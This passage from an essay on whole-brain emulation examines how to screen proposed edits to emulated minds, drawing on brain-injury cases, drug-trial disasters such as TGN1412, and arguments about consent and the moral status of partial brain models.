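A model of only part of the brain may leave out the outcomes that matter most. Generosity, for example, probably depends on memory, mood and what a person thinks others deserve, so simulating a single region would not be enough to measure it. Suffering may be similar. A model of the amygdala can show strong firing without showing whether the person would be terrified, excited or asleep and dreaming.

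Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests for whole emulations, covering memory, planning, language, social understanding and personal recollections as well as patterns of firing. They think that passing even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation is faithful to the original person. A piece of amygdala couldn't take most of these tests. The battery also measures similarity to the original person, while an edit is supposed to change something, so operators would have to list in advance which scores should change and which should stay the same. Because Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change people's personality and goals, an edited emulation should be compared with the emulation just before the edit, rather than with the person before the scan.

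Some effects would build slowly, because brains adapt. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, calm most people from the first dose, but stopping them after weeks of daily use can make anxiety return worse than it was before treatment, because the brain has adjusted to the drug. An edit that strengthened inhibition might likewise lead a brain to weaken its own inhibition over several months. Reversing the edit then would leave the emulation with too little inhibition.

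Running emulations faster solves only part of this problem. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, one of the examples in *The Age of Em*, would get through a year in about nine hours. At that speed, researchers could quickly check partial models for slow effects, provided the learning rules are right, but a whole emulation would still have to live through the full year.

An edited mind might also approve of its edit because of the edit. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains and bodies, quotes a related remark from one respondent. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would express the same enthusiasm, so its enthusiasm is no evidence that the person survived. Similarly, an edit that made an emulation less inclined to worry would probably also make it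 worry less about having been edited.

Doctors have faced this problem in people. In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease. His brain stimulator let him move but also made him manic, and he had run up serious debts. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but able to think clearly. His doctors asked him to decide in that state, and he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

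Operators could copy this method by undoing an edit and then asking the emulation for its verdict. They would have to keep its memories of the edited period, because an emulation restored from an earlier backup would not remember the period it was being asked to judge. But the emulation would also keep some of what it learned while edited, so even this verdict wouldn't be fully independent of the edit.

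### The validation dilemma

Showing that a filter catches more than 95% of harmful edits would take at least 59 edits already known to be harmful. The only certain way to learn that an edit harms a whole mind is to run it on one, so validating the filter would require causing the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

Sandberg described a version of this dilemma for animals in a talk that Gizmodo reported. He said that virtual laboratory animals can't replace real ones until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on real animals. Animal researchers can at least use results from past experiments, but there is no archive of such results for edited human emulations.

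Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that emulates flies, mice and monkeys, then builds Emma, an emulation based on averages from thousands of human brain scans. Engineers tune her connections by trial and error. For the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she is so dysfunctional that nobody can tell whether she is conscious. She then reaches a state resembling dreaming or psychosis, and thinks coherently only after about another million years. Bradley and Saad stress that the story isn't a forecast of how a typical emulation would be treated. If emulations did arrive this way, their builders would have, as a by-product, a long record of parameter settings and bad results before anyone proposed a deliberate edit.

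Such a record would help less than its size suggests, because most of the failures would come from brains that had never worked, whereas an edit makes a small change to a brain that does. The failures would also create obligations. Carboncopies lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations as a key issue for the field, and BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that if it is wrong to switch such emulations off, their makers could end up with many "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Anyone who deliberately created harmed emulations to validate a filter would take on the same burden.

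Researchers could validate one part of the filter without causing new harm. People who already have panic disorder might volunteer for emulation, and their emulations would presumably have panic attacks too. If partial models cut from these emulations crossed the filter's panic threshold during attacks and models from other volunteers didn't, that would support the step that converts firing into an endpoint. This result wouldn't show that the filter correctly predicts which edits cause panic.

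### Evidence that could stand in for edited minds

Brain injuries provide the most direct human evidence about what happens when part of the threat system stops working. Three cases suggest that weakening the amygdala would not reduce every kind of fear. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalas of a woman known to researchers as S.M. She handled snakes with curiosity, and haunted houses and horror films didn't frighten her. But in 2013 Feinstein and colleagues reported that S.M. and two other people with the same damage all panicked when they inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation. Only 3 of 12 healthy people panicked.

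A filter that modelled only the amygdala would probably miss this kind of panic. Researchers could test a broader model by deleting its amygdala and checking that external threats lose their effect while suffocation still causes a strong response. However, the evidence comes from only three patients, whose brains had years to adapt to the damage. An edit would also usually weaken connections rather than destroy them.

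Electrical stimulation is more like an edit, because doctors can switch it on and off and ask the patient how it feels. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply depressed within seconds when they stimulated a point 2 mm below the one where stimulation relieved her symptoms. She recovered less than 90 seconds after they stopped. Her case would be a demanding test for a brain model, which would have to predict relief at one point and depression at the other. Drug trials include far more people, but a drug acts throughout the brain and the placebo response obscures its effects.

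Animal emulations could supply far more cases. Researchers could edit an emulated mouse and make the same change in living mice with genetic techniques like those in the fly experiments. Hundreds of such pairs would show how often a cut model predicts what happens in the whole animal, and no other source has enough cases to measure this. The living mice would suffer, though, and the emulated ones might too. Mice also can't report feelings, so a filter could do well on them and still be poor at recognising distress in a person.

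The last substitute is for operators to make a series of mild edits to human emulations and extrapolate from the results to larger edits. This is safe only if the effects grow steadily. Suppose a circuit excites itself and has activity s/(1 − g), where s is its input and g is the share of its activity that returns as excitation. With s = 1 and g = 0.80, its activity is 5. An edit that weakens inhibition slightly and raises g to 0.84 increases activity to 6.25. Extending a straight line through these two points gives an activity of 10 at g = 0.96, but the true value is 25, and at g = 1 the activity grows without limit, as in a seizure.

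Smaller steps would reveal the danger earlier. At g = 0.88 activity is 8.3, so the second step of 0.04 adds 2.1, compared with 1.25 for the first. If operators see the effect grow with each equal step, they should stop and return to the model. They would get no such warning if a harm appeared suddenly at a threshold.

### Screening a reduced threat response

An emulation who is often anxious around harmless strangers might ask for a weaker response to threats. Following the approach regulators use for devices, the operators would start with a narrow question: would weakening the sensory inputs to her amygdala by 30% calm her response to harmless threats without blunting her response to real danger or causing panic? The context of use would also be narrow, because the operators would use the models only to decide whether she may try the edit briefly. The model risk would be high because that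 decision would rest on the models alone and a mistake could cause terror.

The operators then build partial models from her emulation and from those of twenty consenting volunteers, some of whom have panic disorder. Each model includes the amygdala, the hippocampus, parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the areas of the brainstem that respond to suffocation. The operators expose every model to harmless threats, severe threats and simulated suffocation, and test edits weaker and stronger than the one they plan to use.

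Before running anything, they fix the pass marks. For example, the response to harmless threats must fall by at least 20%, the response to severe threats by no more than 10%, and the response to suffocation must not rise. A simple formula shows why the choice of connections matters. Suppose the amygdala's response to an input x, on a scale of 0 to 100, is

R = 100·x/(x + 10)

so that it levels off when the input is strong. A harmless stranger provides an input of 2 and an attacker provides 50.

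| Edit | Harmless stranger | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Inputs weakened by 15% | 14.5 (−13%) | 81.0 (−3%) |
| Inputs weakened by 30% | 12.3 (−26%) | 77.8 (−7%) |
| Inputs weakened by 50% | 9.1 (−45%) | 71.4 (−14%) |
| Outputs weakened by 30% | 11.7 (−30%) | 58.3 (−30%) |

Only the 30% cut to the inputs passes. The 15% cut does too little, the 50% cut leaves the emulation less able to recognise an attacker, and weakening the outputs reduces both responses equally.

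The result also depends on whose brain is edited. In a less sensitive amygdala, where 40 replaces 10 in the formula, the same 30% cut lowers the response to an attacker from 55.6 to 46.7, a fall of 16%, and the edit fails the test. Averaging the results of the twenty-one models could hide this failure. If the emulation's own model passes comfortably, the operators might still go ahead for her, but they shouldn't offer the edit to others without checking each brain.

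Some apparent failures may be numerical artifacts. Linssen and Koene warn that a simulation with too large a time step can make neurons fire together artificially, which might look like the start of a seizure. The operators should repeat any suspicious run with half the time step and count it as a failure if the synchrony persists.

The second model should have different errors from the first. Another detailed cut of the same regions would share the first model's boundary errors. A coarse model of the whole brain, with one unit per region like the models researchers now fit to patients' scans, includes the feedback that the cut leaves out but represents each region crudely. If the edit passes in both models, the operators have better evidence than two detailed cuts could give them. They should use the coarse model only once, after the design is finished.

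### Why one emulation should go first

In March 2006, eight healthy men in a London hospital took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo, and the staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms appeared after roughly an hour, by which time nearly everyone had received a dose. All six men given the drug became critically ill within a day as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. They survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

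In animal tests, monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg of the antibody, and the men received 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of that. Eastwood and colleagues later traced the difference in reactions to a type of immune cell that carries the antibody's target in humans but not in those monkeys. The 500-fold safety margin gave little protection because the monkey was the wrong model. Even at the lower dose, the antibody probably occupied about 90% of its targets in the men.

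Later that year, an expert group set up by the British government recommended that researchers give high-risk drugs to one person first and wait before treating the next. The EMA adopted similar guidance in 2007. It also advised basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect, as well as on the largest amount that seemed safe in animals. If the staff had waited two hours after the first infusion of TGN1412, one man would probably have been injured instead of six, though neither change would have made the drug harmless.

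The same reasoning supports exposing a single emulation to an edit that has passed every model. The operators should start with the smallest change that the models predict will have any effect, and run it for one second. If nothing goes wrong, they can lengthen the exposure tenfold each time, to 10 seconds, 100 seconds, 17 minutes, about 3 hours and about 28 hours, then repeat the sequence with a larger change. If the edit causes panic after a minute, the panic will first appear in the 100-second run and last at most 40 seconds, even if every monitor fails.

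The monitors should pause the emulation as soon as its activity crosses a harm threshold or it asks to stop. They should also pause it if it doesn't confirm every ten seconds that it wants to continue, because an edit might remove the ability or the wish to object. A result outside the predicted range should end the test even if it looks like an improvement, because it means the models are wrong about this edit.

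Doctors can't pause a patient, so those in London had to treat six men while the reaction ran its course. An operator could pause an emulation in the middle of a thought and study the recordings for a month, and the emulation wouldn't notice the gap. Long waits between exposures therefore place almost no burden on the subject, and there is little excuse for hurrying.

Waiting after the first dose doesn't protect against harm that accumulates. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes took repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on an enzyme in the brain and body. Earlier groups had tolerated single doses of up to 100 mg and ten daily doses of 20 mg. At 50 mg a day, one man fell ill on the fifth day and later died. The staff gave the other volunteers another dose the morning after he went to hospital, and several of them developed neurological symptoms. The following year, the EMA expanded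 its guidance on repeated doses and on when to stop.

If an edit is meant to be permanent, operators could apply it to several copies of an emulation and run one copy faster than the rest. At ten times the speed, that copy will have lived with the edit for ten weeks when the others have had it for one, and the operators can withdraw the edit from the others if the faster copy deteriorates. Because the copies start out identical, the faster copy's experience would predict theirs far better than one volunteer's reaction predicts another's. It would be a much poorer guide to how emulations of other people would respond.

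### Objections to screening

The filter may harm the partial brain models it uses to test edits. Bostrom (2006) examines partial duplicates of a brain and asks whether experience can come in different degrees and quantities. Nobody can settle that question by looking at a model's firing. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. Some partial models of a human threat system might meet that standard, and the filter would frighten them thousands of times.

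Suppose the filter tests 200 harmful edits on partial models, and each edit puts twenty of them into a panic-like state for ten seconds, for a total of 40,000 seconds. Without the filter, each edit would put one whole emulation into panic for a minute, for a total of 12,000 seconds. A filter that catches 85% of the edits prevents 10,200 seconds of panic in whole emulations. If both kinds of panic are equally intense, the filter reduces expected suffering only if a partial model is less than about a quarter as likely as a whole emulation to be a subject.

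The best reply is to shorten the tests. If operators stop each run one second after it crosses the panic threshold, the total falls to 4,000 seconds, and the filter does less harm than it prevents even if partial models are just as likely to suffer. Operators can also test edits on the smallest models first and use larger ones only for edits that pass. These measures won't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to create subjects for testing, even if the total is favourable.

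A second worry is that screening will make operators reckless. In the previous section's example, the filter lowers the share of harmful edits from 20% to 4.5%. If operators respond by trying five times as many edits, they will harm more emulations than they would have without the filter. Competition could push them to take such risks. Shulman argues that when small gains in productivity decide which emulations can afford to keep running, the pressure could force many to adopt changes that raise the risk of insanity.

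Limiting what a pass permits would address much of this. A pass should allow only one brief exposure, and an outside body should cap the number of exposures. Chomanski (2022) discusses how emulated minds are vulnerable to the people who run them, and sees institutions as part of the solution for animal emulations. For human emulations, the outside body could also control the pass marks and the stop switch, so that a company behind schedule couldn't weaken either. But this only works if operators can't move to a country without such rules.

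Informed consent to the first test is also doubtful, since nobody knows what the edit feels like. The TGN1412 volunteers didn't know what would happen to them either, and society still allows people to accept unknown risks if researchers are honest about what is unknown. Sandberg told Live Science that views on which risks and suffering are unacceptable in self-experimentation have changed over time. An emulation would have some protections that those men lacked, including a one-second limit on the first exposure.

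The person who agrees to the test and the copy who undergoes it share a past, but *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that some supporters of emulation think a copy immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it would be a death. The operators should therefore ask the copy to consent again after it wakes and before they apply the edit, and agree with it on what will happen after the test. If the copy would rather continue than be deleted, someone has to pay to run it, perhaps indefinitely.

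Honest consent also limits what operators can test. Bradley and Saad's fictional company secretly places Emma in virtual situations to see how she behaves. Operators testing a reduced threat response would be tempted to do the same, because an emulation that knows an attacker is simulated may not react as it would to a real one. They could instead ask permission to stage a scare at an unannounced time, as psychologists sometimes do, and accept less clear results.

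The reply fails completely if the operators have shaped the volunteer's willingness. Shulman describes groups of emulations that accept deletion for a shared cause, and expects their makers to strengthen that motivation with psychological techniques. A volunteer made this way would agree to almost anything. Consent should come from someone the operators have never edited, and preferably also from the original person before the scan.
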